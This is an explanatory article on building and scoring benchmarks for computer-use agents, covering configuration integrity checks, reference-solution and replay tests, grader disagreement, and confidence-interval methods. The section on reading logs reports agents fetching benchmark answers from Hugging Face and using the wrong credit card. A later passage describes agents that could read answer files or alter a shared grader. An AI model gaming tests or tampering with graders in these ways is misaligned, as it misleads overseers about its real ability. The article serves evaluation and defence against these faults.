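Suppose the designers add a second instruction, "Send $20 to Bob", and profiles 9 and 10 each have at least $20. Eight profiles pass the checks for this instruction: 1 to 6, 9 and 10. Profile 6 passes because its old payment was for a different amount. If the evaluator runs both instructions equally often and spreads each instruction's runs evenly over its compatible profiles, profiles 1 to 5 receive 81% of all runs. Anything unusual about those five users, such as a very long contact list, then has a large effect on the score. The evaluator could correct this by giving each profile a fixed share of the runs.

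Filtering also removes situations that occur in ordinary use, since people sometimes ask an assistant to send money they don't have. An agent that notices the low balance and reports it is more useful than one that keeps retrying the transfer, but the filtered benchmark doesn't test for this. Designers could keep profiles 7 to 10 as deliberately infeasible tasks, with a grader that checks whether the agent explains the problem and leaves the account unchanged.

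Readers can judge these effects only if the designers publish how many configurations they rejected and why. D'Oro and colleagues don't give this number, and it can't be reliably calculated from the size of the benchmark because the numbers of profiles, themes and starting screens are approximate. With an average of exactly ten of each, the 4,300 instructions would give 4.3 million combinations, so keeping 3.2 million would mean rejecting about a quarter. But if the averages were all 9.1, there would have been only about 3.2 million combinations to begin with, and the checks would have rejected almost none.

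In a 2026 talk about work with colleagues, D'Oro compared the system to a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, saying it "rejects the broken ones". D'Oro gave no count of these in the talk either. D'Oro has since founded Programma, a company that builds verification infrastructure for computer-use agents, and therefore has a commercial interest in convincing developers that they need such checks.

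### How ten other benchmarks rate

Integrity checking is one of five criteria that D'Oro and colleagues call PRISM, after their initials:

- **Privileged verification:** the grader reads the app's internal state instead of judging screenshots.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and work like real products.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** an automatic check covers every configuration.
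- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment needs nothing from outside and resets exactly.
- **Multifactorial variability:** at least two aspects, such as data and appearance, vary independently.

The ten benchmarks they rated include VisualWebArena, which extends WebArena to tasks that involve images; DigiData-Bench, which uses live apps on real Android devices; and WorkArena, which runs on copies of ServiceNow that the company hosts.

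| Benchmark | Privileged | Realistic | Integrity | Sandboxed | Multifactorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| OSWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| MobileWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| VisualWebArena | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| WorkArena | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| REAL | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DigiData-Bench | No | Yes | No | No | No |
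| WebVoyager | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenApps | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| MiniWoB++ | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| DigiWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the ten fully meets the integrity criterion. Three get partial credit because their setup code prepares what a task needs, and the other seven get none. D'Oro and colleagues wrote the rubric themselves, and its description of a full pass closely matches DigiWorld's process, in which an offline program verifies that every configuration is feasible, coherent and not already solved.

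WorkArena's "no" is the easiest rating to dispute. The rubric reserves "no" for benchmarks without any automated safeguards, but Drouin and colleagues report that each task has a hand-written script that completes it automatically. They use these scripts to make sure that tasks are feasible and to find tasks broken by ServiceNow updates. *WorkArena++* (2024) confirms that every WorkArena task has both a script and a grader. "Partly" would be fairer, but a full pass would be too generous. Drouin and colleagues don't report running the scripts on all 19,912 versions of their tasks, and completing a task with a script doesn't show that the task wasn't already solved at the start.

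Benchmarks with the same rating can also differ greatly. AndroidWorld and MobileWorld both partly meet the criterion. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports a score of 100% on AndroidWorld, which suggests that an agent can pass at least one version of each of the benchmark's 116 task templates. But MobileWorld includes the eight shopping tasks that every model failed.

### A specification for a checker

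The checker should read everything that can determine whether the task is possible. This includes the final instruction with all its values, the order of any steps, and the complete starting state, with files, settings, clock, theme and opening screen as well as the database. It also needs the app's limits, a description of what each page allows and a list of what the device supports. If the task refers to a photo or document, the checker has to open it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional software tasks, includes a test of whether such a file exists, whether it could contain the required information and whether the agent needs it. The checker also needs the grader, along with several invented final states and the score each should receive.

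For each configuration, the checker should output "accepted", "rejected" or "could not check", with every reason for that result. It should also store the values it filled in, the expected answer and the grader's score on the starting state. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a checker that gives each property a status of PASS, FAIL, BLOCKED or WARN and sends failed tasks back with notes for repair. It then combines the results into a score out of 100 and accepts tasks above 80. With a single total, a task could be accepted despite a fault that makes it useless. For example, a task with no working grader could pass if the test of the grader counted for less than 20 points. The published summary should give the number of rejections by reason, scenario, profile and theme.

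The checker has to run again whenever one of its inputs changes. A new app version can move a button, and a repaired grader can make a previously sound profile pre-solved. D'Oro and colleagues say that the check for a live environment must use the current state, so it has to be repeated before each evaluation. Self-hosted environments also need a smaller test before each run, because setup can fail or produce different data. According to D'Oro and colleagues, DigiWorld's software fills in placeholders when it resets an app, so an earlier check may not have covered exactly the same records. STAGE-Claw's checker rebuilds each environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, notes and emails. If the two copies differ, approving one doesn't guarantee that the agent will receive a sound task.

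## Checking task configurations by running them

To find out whether a payment app's "Send" button works, someone has to start the environment, carry out the task and run the grader. This can take minutes per configuration, whereas a data check takes a fraction of a second but can't detect a broken button.

### Five tests and their limits

The table applies five tests to the payment task from the previous section, "Send $200 to Bob".

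| Test | What the evaluator does | Required result | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Runs a script that pays Bob through the app | Pass | The grader may reject other correct routes |
| Do-nothing agent | Starts the task and stops at once | Fail | The grader may accept careless work |
| Wrong solution | Sends Bob $20, or sends $200 to Alice | Fail | The grader may accept a mistake nobody tried |
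| Two resets | Prepares the task twice and compares the results | Same state | Both copies may contain the same fault |
| Repeated runs | Runs the reference solution many times | Same verdict | The task may fail on another machine or date |

The reference solution should use the same screen and controls as the agent. A script that writes the payment straight into the database would pass even if the "Send" button were broken. The person who writes the solution also tends to know what the grader checks, so a pass doesn't show that the instruction contains enough information. A second person who sees only the instruction can test whether it does.

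The do-nothing test needs an exception for tasks where the right response is to refuse, like some of τ-bench's airline tasks, unless the grader requires the agent to state its refusal.

An evaluator can make wrong solutions by changing one thing in the reference solution, such as a value, a recipient or the last step. Some graders apply a similar test to every run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in CyberGym, a security benchmark in which the agent writes an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. The grader tries the input on the flawed version and on the repaired one, and passes it only if the flawed version crashes and the repaired one does not.

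Two resets in a row can match even if the reset never clears an agent's changes, because no agent has changed anything yet. Running the reference solution between the two resets exposes this fault. The comparison should ignore values that are meant to differ, such as session numbers. Comparing resets from the same day also can't reveal that a task depends on the date. Shi and colleagues mention a software task whose verdict depends on the current year, which an evaluator could discover by moving the machine's clock forward.

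If repeated runs give different results, the evaluator can save one final state and grade it several times. Different verdicts suggest that the grader is causing the variation. If the verdicts match, the variation probably comes from the environment or the solution script.

### How many runs expose an unreliable task

Suppose a reference solution passes with probability q. The probability that n independent runs all pass is qⁿ, so a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure requires qⁿ ≤ 0.1, or:

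n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(q)

For q = 0.9, this gives 21.9, so the evaluator needs 22 runs. Three runs would miss the problem 73% of the time.

| Reference solution passes | Runs needed for a 90% chance of one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |

Running every task in a 1,000-task benchmark 22 times, at two minutes per run, takes about 733 machine hours, or a little over seven hours on 100 machines. The evaluator can stop testing a task after its first failure, but reliable tasks, which are usually the majority, need all 22 runs.

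Two runs per task are enough to show that a benchmark has a problem, but not to find every faulty task. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks pass 90% of the time, the two runs will give different results for about 18 of them. Together, those 100 tasks would lower a perfect agent's score by one percentage point. A task that passes 99% of the time has almost no effect on the score and is rarely worth running 230 times.

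The formula assumes independent runs, but 22 runs on one machine in one afternoon share the same network, software and date. In FeatureBench, a benchmark where agents add features to existing software projects, all 200 reference solutions passed in local containers, but two failed on a cloud service. One failed because a download timed out and the other because a mathematics library crashed. Spreading the runs over several machines and days makes such failures easier to find.

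### Published solutions that fail their own tests

Harbor is a software library, first developed for Terminal-Bench, that runs agents in isolated environments. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks to its format, which requires an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution for each task. For each benchmark, a contributor rebuilds the environment, connects the original grading code and runs the published solutions. The contributor has to explain any solution that fails.

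The contributor then runs the same agent and model on the original and converted benchmarks, usually three times each, and compares the average scores. An automatic reviewer checks that the solutions ran successfully, up to three people review the work, and the team's leader approves it.

On several well-known benchmarks, some published solutions failed.

| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Reported causes of failure |
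|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99.2% of 500 | Data or infrastructure errors (4 tasks) |
| SWT-Bench | 97.7% of 433 | An error in reading the list of tests (9 tasks) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 97% of 731 | Invalid solutions (15) and time limits (9) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 93.1% | No graphics processor on the test machine (7) |
| GSO | 87.3% of 102 | Variation in measured speed (13) |

The examples from Shi and colleagues don't support their claim that such failures usually come from changes in the environment since release. Such changes could explain the four failures on SWE-bench Verified and perhaps some of the nine timeouts. But the invalid solutions and the parsing error are faults in the benchmarks, and the missing graphics processors are a limitation of the test machines. In GSO, agents must make code run faster, so its verdicts depend on timings that vary from run to run.

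The grading script for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, also needed corrections, 11 in total, before the reference answers to all 479 converted tasks passed.

Some benchmarks can be tested this way only in part or not at all. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, comes without reference solutions. CyberGym has solutions for its 1,507 tasks, but running all of them requires about 10 terabytes of software images, so the team ran only ten of the tasks.

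### Broken tasks with working solutions

A benchmark can pass the solution test and still contain tasks that no agent can complete. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps, and its reference solutions passed on all 800 tasks. Yet all four GAIA2 tasks that reached the team's human reviewers were broken, because the grader waited for a simulated event that the converted version never triggered. One agent worked for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty lists of notifications.

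This probably happened because the solutions ran in GAIA2's own system, while agents such as Claude Code connected to the apps differently. The test had shown that the tasks could be solved through an interface those agents didn't have.

In AA-LCR, a set of questions about long documents, the solutions to all 99 converted tasks passed, but several reference answers were wrong. A solution that simply repeats the stored answer will pass a grader that checks against the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. The reviewers noticed the errors because all 16 combinations of model and agent software had independently reached the same answer, which differed from the reference answer and turned out to be correct.

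A task from the software project Teleport had a subtler fault. The reference solution passed because it added a test file that the grader needed. The instruction didn't ask agents to write this file, and the grader didn't supply it when running on their work. Eleven agents wrote the requested feature correctly but failed because the file was missing.

### Testing generated websites

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI agents to generate whole websites and tasks. The first plans a task, and the second builds the site and writes a solution. The third checks the site against quality rules and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays.

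The fourth agent then opens the site in the browser that the tested agents will use and follows the written solution, looking at the page before each action. It also checks whether the solution's reasoning leads to the stored answer. A task fails if the final result doesn't match that answer, the solution takes more than 50 steps, or the same action fails three times in a row. Using the browser can reveal problems that the third agent misses because it works only with the code, such as a button that disappears when the page loads.

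Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed and about 26% failed. The failure rate doesn't measure the share of impossible tasks, because an AI agent can misread a page and reject a sound task. The agent can also pass a task with a vague instruction, since it already has the solution.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* runs each of its ten websites on a formal model that lists the site's possible states and the effect of every action. For each of the 1,800 tasks, a program fills the site with items so that exactly one meets the instruction's requirements. The program then derives a reference solution from the model, so nobody has to record one by hand.

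The developers test each site's model and interface, replay the derived solutions and inspect the results by hand. Replay is necessary because a solution derived from the model works only if the buttons on the page behave as they do in the model.

The program also adds decoys that look the same as the right item in a list but differ on a page the agent has to open, for instance in the seller's name. An evaluator could run the wrong-solution test by completing the task with a decoy and checking that the grader rejects it.

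Claude's computer-use agent completed 85.3% of the tasks, so at most about 15% can be unsolvable if those completions were judged correctly. Some or all of the rest may be solvable but too hard for that agent.

### Letting two graders disagree

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications. An AI agent writes a checking program for each application, which reads settings, files and databases directly. The agent tests the program on examples that should pass and others that should fail, and on problems such as a missing file, and corrects it until the tests succeed.

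The team then looks for errors that those tests missed. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the software saves the final state of each run. The checking program and a language model separately evaluate every requirement. If they disagree and the program is at fault, an AI system may change the program's code or documentation, but not the task, the saved state or the expected result. The revised program then evaluates the same state again, for up to three rounds.

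The two graders disagreed on at least one requirement in 159 of 450 such runs. The researchers traced 76 of these cases, or 17% of all runs, to the checking program, although every program had already passed its own tests. The system repaired 68 of the 76, including 47 in the first round.

On a separate set of 120 runs, the programs agreed with human judges 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards. A language model judging the same runs agreed with the human judges on only 95 of the 120, or 79%. It worked from screenshots, so it could easily miss that an agent had typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. Changing the programs to match the model whenever they disagreed would therefore have introduced new errors.

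The method also can't find mistakes that both graders make. If a program and a model both accept a payment to the wrong Bob, there is no disagreement to investigate. Having people judge a sample of the cases where the graders agree would show roughly how often this happens.

Some requirements are unsuited to being checked by a program. For example, it may be hard to tell from a file made in the drawing application Draw.io whether an arrow visibly connects two boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one such requirement and left them out of the benchmark.

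### Scheduled replay on live websites

A task that passes on a live website today can break next week, so the evaluator has to repeat the test. Pan and colleagues built a maintenance system in WebCanvas that does this. When a person first demonstrates a task, a browser extension records each action, the value entered, the position on the screen and the element's place in the page's code. A program replays these steps on the live site on a schedule, using the recorded details to find each button or field again. It reports any step or milestone that no longer works, with an error message.

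A person reads the report and tries the task. If the goal is still possible, they record a new route and update the milestones. If not, they delete the task. Of the 18 tasks fixed in the first three months, 11 were still possible, so automatic deletion would have removed them unnecessarily.

The 542 tasks have 4,550 recorded steps in total. At five seconds per step, one browser could replay them all in a little over six hours, so frequent checks would be practical. A task that breaks stays in use until the next check. With monthly checks, a broken task would affect results for about two weeks on average.

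Replay is safe here because the tasks need no login and involve no irreversible actions. An evaluator couldn't replay a real hotel booking every week. A successful replay proves less on a live site than on a fixed copy, because the recorded steps may still lead to the expected web address after the shop has changed what its "under $50" filter includes.

### Reading the logs afterwards

Some faults appear only when an agent does something the designers didn't expect. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and used language models to help inspect the logs from four of them. They found that some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face to get the answers instead of solving the tasks, and some used the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks.

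The logs also revealed faults in the test materials. The software for one τ-bench agent contained leaked test data, which made the agent's results invalid. The instructions for AssistantBench told agents not to guess, and some models then withheld correct answers because of uncertainty about their evidence. Running a reference solution would not reveal this problem, because a script submits its answer regardless of the instructions.

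Shi and colleagues describe two other ways to cheat. The agent may be able to read the answer file in its container, or to alter the grader's software because the agent and grader share a container. In either case, the reference solution still passes and a do-nothing agent still fails. Before accepting a converted benchmark, the team now requires measures such as limiting internet access or running the grader separately.

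Inspecting logs only at the end can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak in the τ-bench agent after paying for its runs. Running an evaluation in stages reduces this risk. Shi's team first ran every agent on 1% of a benchmark's tasks, then on 10%, and checked the results before running the rest.

Language models can read far more logs than people can, but their conclusions need checking. When two groups of people labelled why agents had failed, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with the human labels was 0.51 after 14 rounds of adjustment.

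### Hard tasks and broken tasks

Deleting every task that no agent has solved is a much easier way to clean a benchmark. The main objection is that this removes hard tasks along with broken ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are unsolvable and 100 are valid but very hard, with a 2% chance of success per attempt. After 18 attempts at each task, about 70 of the hard ones will still be unsolved. Deleting every unsolved task removes those 70 along with the 50 unsolvable ones, so more than half of the deleted tasks are valid.

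The deletion also makes later progress look smaller. On the 950 valid tasks, an agent that can do all the hard ones would score 10.5 points more than one that can do none of them, but on the 880 tasks left after the deletion, it would score only 3.4 points more.

Deleting tasks also favours the agents that evaluators used for the filtering. If a new model can solve tasks that the older ones failed, the benchmark cannot measure that improvement because it no longer contains those tasks.

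Keeping every unsolved task is no better, because many are broken. To build Harbor-Index, a small benchmark of difficult tasks, Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, people cut them further to just over 110, and a panel chose 100. After repairs and further removals, 82 remained. Roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken.

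The AI auditor probably removed some good tasks too. In a comparison on 74 tasks, a stronger model accepted 21, and the auditor rejected five of these. It accepted none that the stronger model rejected.

Agents' failures are a better reason to inspect a task than to delete it, especially when the failures are identical, because hard tasks usually lead different agents to different mistakes. On one FeatureBench task, 14 runs by five combinations of model and software produced exactly the same output, with 53 failed tests and one passed. The tests expected the new code to have a particular name that the instruction didn't mention.

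### Independent proof and its cost

The best reply to the objection is to require proof that a task can be solved, whether or not the tested agents solve it. A task stays if a person or a script can complete it through the agent's interface, even if every agent fails. If no one can produce a solution, the designers repair the task or set it aside.

WebForge's results suggest that such a test doesn't simply select easy tasks. Yuan's team generated 420 tasks at each of three difficulty levels. The published success rates are consistent with 301 easy, 340 medium and 293 hard tasks remaining after the test, so it rejected 28% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 58% of the remaining hard tasks, and the weakest completed 2.4%.

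Checking tasks by running them mainly requires expert time. A person would need roughly 170 hours to work through the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 once, assuming the average time per task is close to the median of 1.6 hours. Reviewing tasks also takes a lot of work. The rules for Harbor-Index required at least 507 individual reviews between the AI audit and the final release, or about six for every task that was kept.

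For generated tasks, one script can cover many configurations if it reads names and amounts from the starting data. DigiWorld would need one script per scenario. At one minute per run, 100 machines would take about 22 days to test every configuration, but less than an hour and a half to test the sample used in a typical evaluation. The evaluator could therefore draw the sample first and test every configuration in it.

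Tasks that require a better result than anyone has achieved are harder to prove solvable. For some speed-optimisation tasks in Harbor-Index, the pass mark is the best result so far, rounded down to five decimal places. The record run usually scores just above this mark, which shows the mark is reachable. But the same code could fail on the next run if the machine is very slightly slower.

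## What repeated runs and confidence intervals can show

An agent may pass a correctly set up task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a published success rate is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of evaluations. The method's coverage is the share of evaluations in which it actually does so.

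The simplest way to calculate a confidence interval treats every attempt as an independent coin flip. On agent benchmarks, this can make the interval far too narrow.

### Why attempts are not independent coin flips

Suppose a payment app hides its "Send" button behind an unlabelled icon. An agent that doesn't recognise the icon fails every transfer task, such as "Send $50 to Alice" and "Send $200 to Bob". The simple method counts twenty such failures as twenty separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from the same weakness.

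D'Oro and colleagues describe benchmark results as a tree with four levels. A benchmark contains apps, each app contains scenarios, each scenario has configurations, and the agent makes several rollouts on each configuration. Results on the same branch tend to be similar, so an evaluator who runs one scenario a thousand times learns its success rate very precisely but little about other scenarios.

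A formula from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If an agent makes N attempts at each of M tasks, the variance of its average score is:

τ²/M + q/(N × M)

Here τ² is the variance in true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt's outcome. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

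In the paper's simulated example, an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and passes 48% of the attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in the pass rate) of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the grouping of attempts by task gives 7.3 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the pass rate, so the margin grows from 5 points to 14. The smaller margin would have been right for 400 different tasks attempted once each.

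The right margin also depends on whether the evaluator cares only about these 20 tasks or treats them as a sample of a wider range of work. For the 20 tasks alone, the standard error is 2.0 points, and enough attempts could bring it close to zero. The 7.3-point figure applies to the wider range.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in simulated workspaces, reports a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task in a pilot. By a standard formula, m attempts per task then multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.48, compared with the same number of independent attempts. The 100 results from five attempts at each of 20 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 34 independent results.

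### The Wilson interval

At the lowest level of the tree, the evaluator has a few rollouts on one configuration. The usual formula for the interval, known as the Wald interval, is:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, R is the number of rollouts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an agent succeeds three times out of three, p̂ is 1, the expression under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This excludes any chance of failure, even though an agent with a true success rate of 50% would pass all three attempts one time in eight.

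The Wald interval goes wrong because it calculates the noise from the observed rate. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which considers each possible true rate p and calculates the noise that p would produce. It keeps every p for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. The centre and half-width are:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)

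With three successes in three attempts, z²/R is about 1.28. The interval's centre is 1.640/2.281, or about 0.72, and its half-width is about 0.28, so it runs from about 0.44 to 1.00. With 20 successes in 20 attempts, it would run from about 0.84 to 1.00.

| Successes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.13 to 1.20 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
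| 10 of 20 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

With two successes in three runs, the Wald interval includes success rates above 100%. With ten successes in 20 runs, the Wald and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. In a simulation based on DigiWorld results, Wald intervals from three runs contained the true success rate 25% of the time, compared with close to 95% for Wilson intervals.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

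The Wilson interval describes one configuration. To get an interval for the whole benchmark, D'Oro and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. Theirs is hierarchical because it redraws at several levels of the tree:

1. In each app, draw as many scenarios as the app has, at random and with replacement. Some scenarios appear twice and others not at all.
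2. For each scenario drawn, redraw the instructions, data, themes and starting screens separately.
3. For each configuration, redraw its rollouts.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps.
5. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose an app has three scenarios, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. One draw might pick the first scenario twice and the second once, for an average of 77%. Another might pick the third twice and the second once, for 23%. The range is wide because the app's score depends heavily on which scenarios the designers happened to write.

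The procedure never redraws the apps, because the designers chose them deliberately. Each app counts equally, so the music app's 14 scenarios together have as much weight as the e-commerce app's 58. The interval therefore shows how the score might change with other scenarios in the same 15 apps, but not how the agent would do in a different app.

### Coverage in simulation

D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. Each evaluation had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts per configuration, or 9,720 rollouts. The apps' success rates ranged from 16% to 62%. Success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across scenarios in the same app and 5 points across configurations of the same scenario. The team based these figures on DigiWorld results.

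| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Redrawing rollouts alone does so badly because the resulting interval misses most of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of scenarios. In a rough calculation with 120 scenarios and a standard deviation of 25 points across them, the choice of scenarios gives the score a standard error of 25/√120, or 2.3 points. The randomness of 9,720 rollouts contributes only about 0.5 points.

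The percentages depend heavily on the simulated conditions. An appendix reports other simulations, with ten scenarios per app. When scenarios differed by only 8 points and configurations by 3, redrawing rollouts alone gave 60% coverage. When neither differed, coverage was 86%, which is still below 95%, partly because redrawing from three successes can only produce three successes.

In both of these simulations, the full method's interval contained the true value every time. It should have missed 5% of the time, so it was wider than necessary. With the 8-point differences, it was five times as wide as the interval from rollouts alone. An interval that is too wide can hide a real difference between agents.

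The cluster bootstrap is a simpler alternative that redraws whole groups and keeps all the results in each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical version as more conservative. *ClawsBench* uses the cluster bootstrap, redrawing whole tasks.

The 25-point figure is also questionable. The observed standard deviation between scenarios was about 39 points, and subtracting the noise from the roughly 57 attempts per scenario would leave about 38, not 25. If real scenarios differ that much, intervals based only on rollouts would do even worse than 17%.

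Bootstrap intervals become less reliable when there are few groups to resample. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis tasks, a 95% bootstrap interval covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for small samples, covered it 93% to 95% of the time. DigiWorld's score for a single app can be based on as few as 14 scenarios, so its intervals for individual apps need similar caution.

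### DigiWorld's results

In April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on all 387 scenarios. Each model received the instruction, the current screenshot and a list of possible actions, such as tapping and typing, but no worked examples. Claude scored highest, at 45.7%, but its confidence interval largely overlapped Gemini's. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both. Results for individual apps had wide intervals despite thousands of rollouts.

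The team concludes that the gap between Claude and Gemini is not statistically meaningful. That is probably right, but overlapping intervals alone don't prove it. If two scores each have a margin of 3 points, their difference has a margin of about 4.2, so scores of 45% and 40% would differ significantly even though their intervals overlap. A confidence interval for the difference would be a more direct test.

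The researchers also estimated how much someone might lose by relying on narrow intervals to choose a model for each app. They multiplied the chance of picking the worse model by the true gap between the two, then added up the results for the apps where an interval indicated a winner. The total was 9.8% with Wald intervals and 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap, which gave a lower total because it indicated no winner for three apps. This calculation counts no loss for apps without an indicated winner, but the person still has to choose a model for them and may choose the worse one.

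### How much one change in the environment matters

DigiWorld's design also lets evaluators change one factor at a time. Across the three models and four factors, the average absolute difference in success rate was between 0.09 and 0.21. For Claude, changing the details of the instruction moved the rate by 0.19 and changing the data moved it by 0.17, slightly more than changing the theme or starting screen did. The effects varied widely between apps. A new theme moved Claude's rate by 0.05 in one shopping app and by 0.31 in the video app.

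These averages still include chance differences, which can be large. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% under both a light and a dark theme, and the evaluator runs 20 rollouts with each. The two measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even though the theme has no effect. With three rollouts each, the average difference is about 31 points. Chance differences are smaller for tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

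The amount of noise in the DigiWorld figures is hard to judge because the paper describes the number of rollouts in three different ways. The account of the experiment gives 20 per configuration, the cost estimate of 7,740 rollouts per model works out at 20 per scenario, and the notes on the simulations refer to three per configuration.

According to those notes, rollout noise also explains almost all the variation between configurations. But the notes also give a success rate of 0% for about 68% of configurations and 100% for about 32%. If repeated attempts nearly always agreed, there would be little rollout noise to explain that variation. The two statements are difficult to reconcile, so the published figures can't show how much of each shift is real.

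An evaluator could measure the noise by testing the same configuration twice. If such repeat runs differ by 0.13 on average and runs with different themes differ by 0.16, the theme's effect is roughly √(0.16² − 0.13²), or 0.09, assuming that both differences follow a bell curve. Ullrich and colleagues made a similar comparison for OpenApps.

### The same total from different tasks

Repeated runs can also reveal differences that a stable score hides. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran several web agents three times each on four of WebArena's self-hosted sites. The table shows how their plain agent, which has no memory of earlier tasks, did on the 187 shopping tasks.

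| Model | Tasks passed in each run | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89, 93, 86 | 101 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70, 73, 73 | 87 | 52 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 88, 83, 87 | 101 | 72 |

GPT-5.4-mini's three scores differed by at most three tasks, but the agent passed 35 tasks in some runs and failed them in others. The scores stayed close because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The tasks it passed in all three runs made up only 28% of the total, but someone who saw only the scores might think it could reliably do 39%.

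Single runs of the same comparison can also support opposite conclusions about which agent is better. On WebArena's 106 Reddit tasks, the researchers compared a plain agent with one that stores useful sequences of steps from earlier tasks, both using Gemini 3 Flash. The agent with memory passed 52 tasks in the first run, 49 in the second and 50 in the third. The plain agent passed 51, 50 and 50. Each agent won one run and they tied in the third, with both totalling 151 passes over the three runs.

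Memory can also make one result depend on another. If a browser crash makes the agent fail an early task, it may miss a lesson that would have helped with later ones. Evaluators can rerun a crashed task for an agent that has no memory without affecting its other results. For the agent with memory, Hajimiri and colleagues had to rerun the task before moving on to the next one.

Runs of the same task often end differently because of small differences early on. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model on a task from the software project Django. The model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one run it then searched a single file, and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the other it searched a whole folder and solved the task. The team had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero,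 but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change the output.

Scores on individual tasks can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* reports that a Qwen model earned 0.80 of the credit on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, earned 0.10 in all three runs. Such consistent failure suggests a fixed cause, which may lie in the agent or the task.

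### How many runs an evaluator needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. If a benchmark's total score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and the true gap between two agents is d, each agent needs about this many runs:

n = 15.7 × σ²/d²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap between two agents at the usual 5% significance level requires nine runs per agent. A 1-point gap requires 36 runs per agent, while a 10-point gap may be clear from one.

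These runs all use the same 500 tasks, so they show which agent is better on those tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against treating variation between runs as the only noise. If one agent passes 50 of 100 questions and another passes 52, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, even if neither agent's answers vary between runs.

### What no interval covers

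Confidence intervals describe how results vary, so they can't reveal an error that affects every result in the same way. If an agent passes 60% of valid tasks but 15% of a benchmark's scenarios are unsolvable, its expected score is 51%. With 7,740 rollouts, an interval that treats the rollouts as independent would be about 50% to 52%. If scenarios differ as much as they do in DigiWorld, an interval that accounts for those differences would be roughly 47% to 55%, which still excludes the agent's 60% pass rate on valid tasks.

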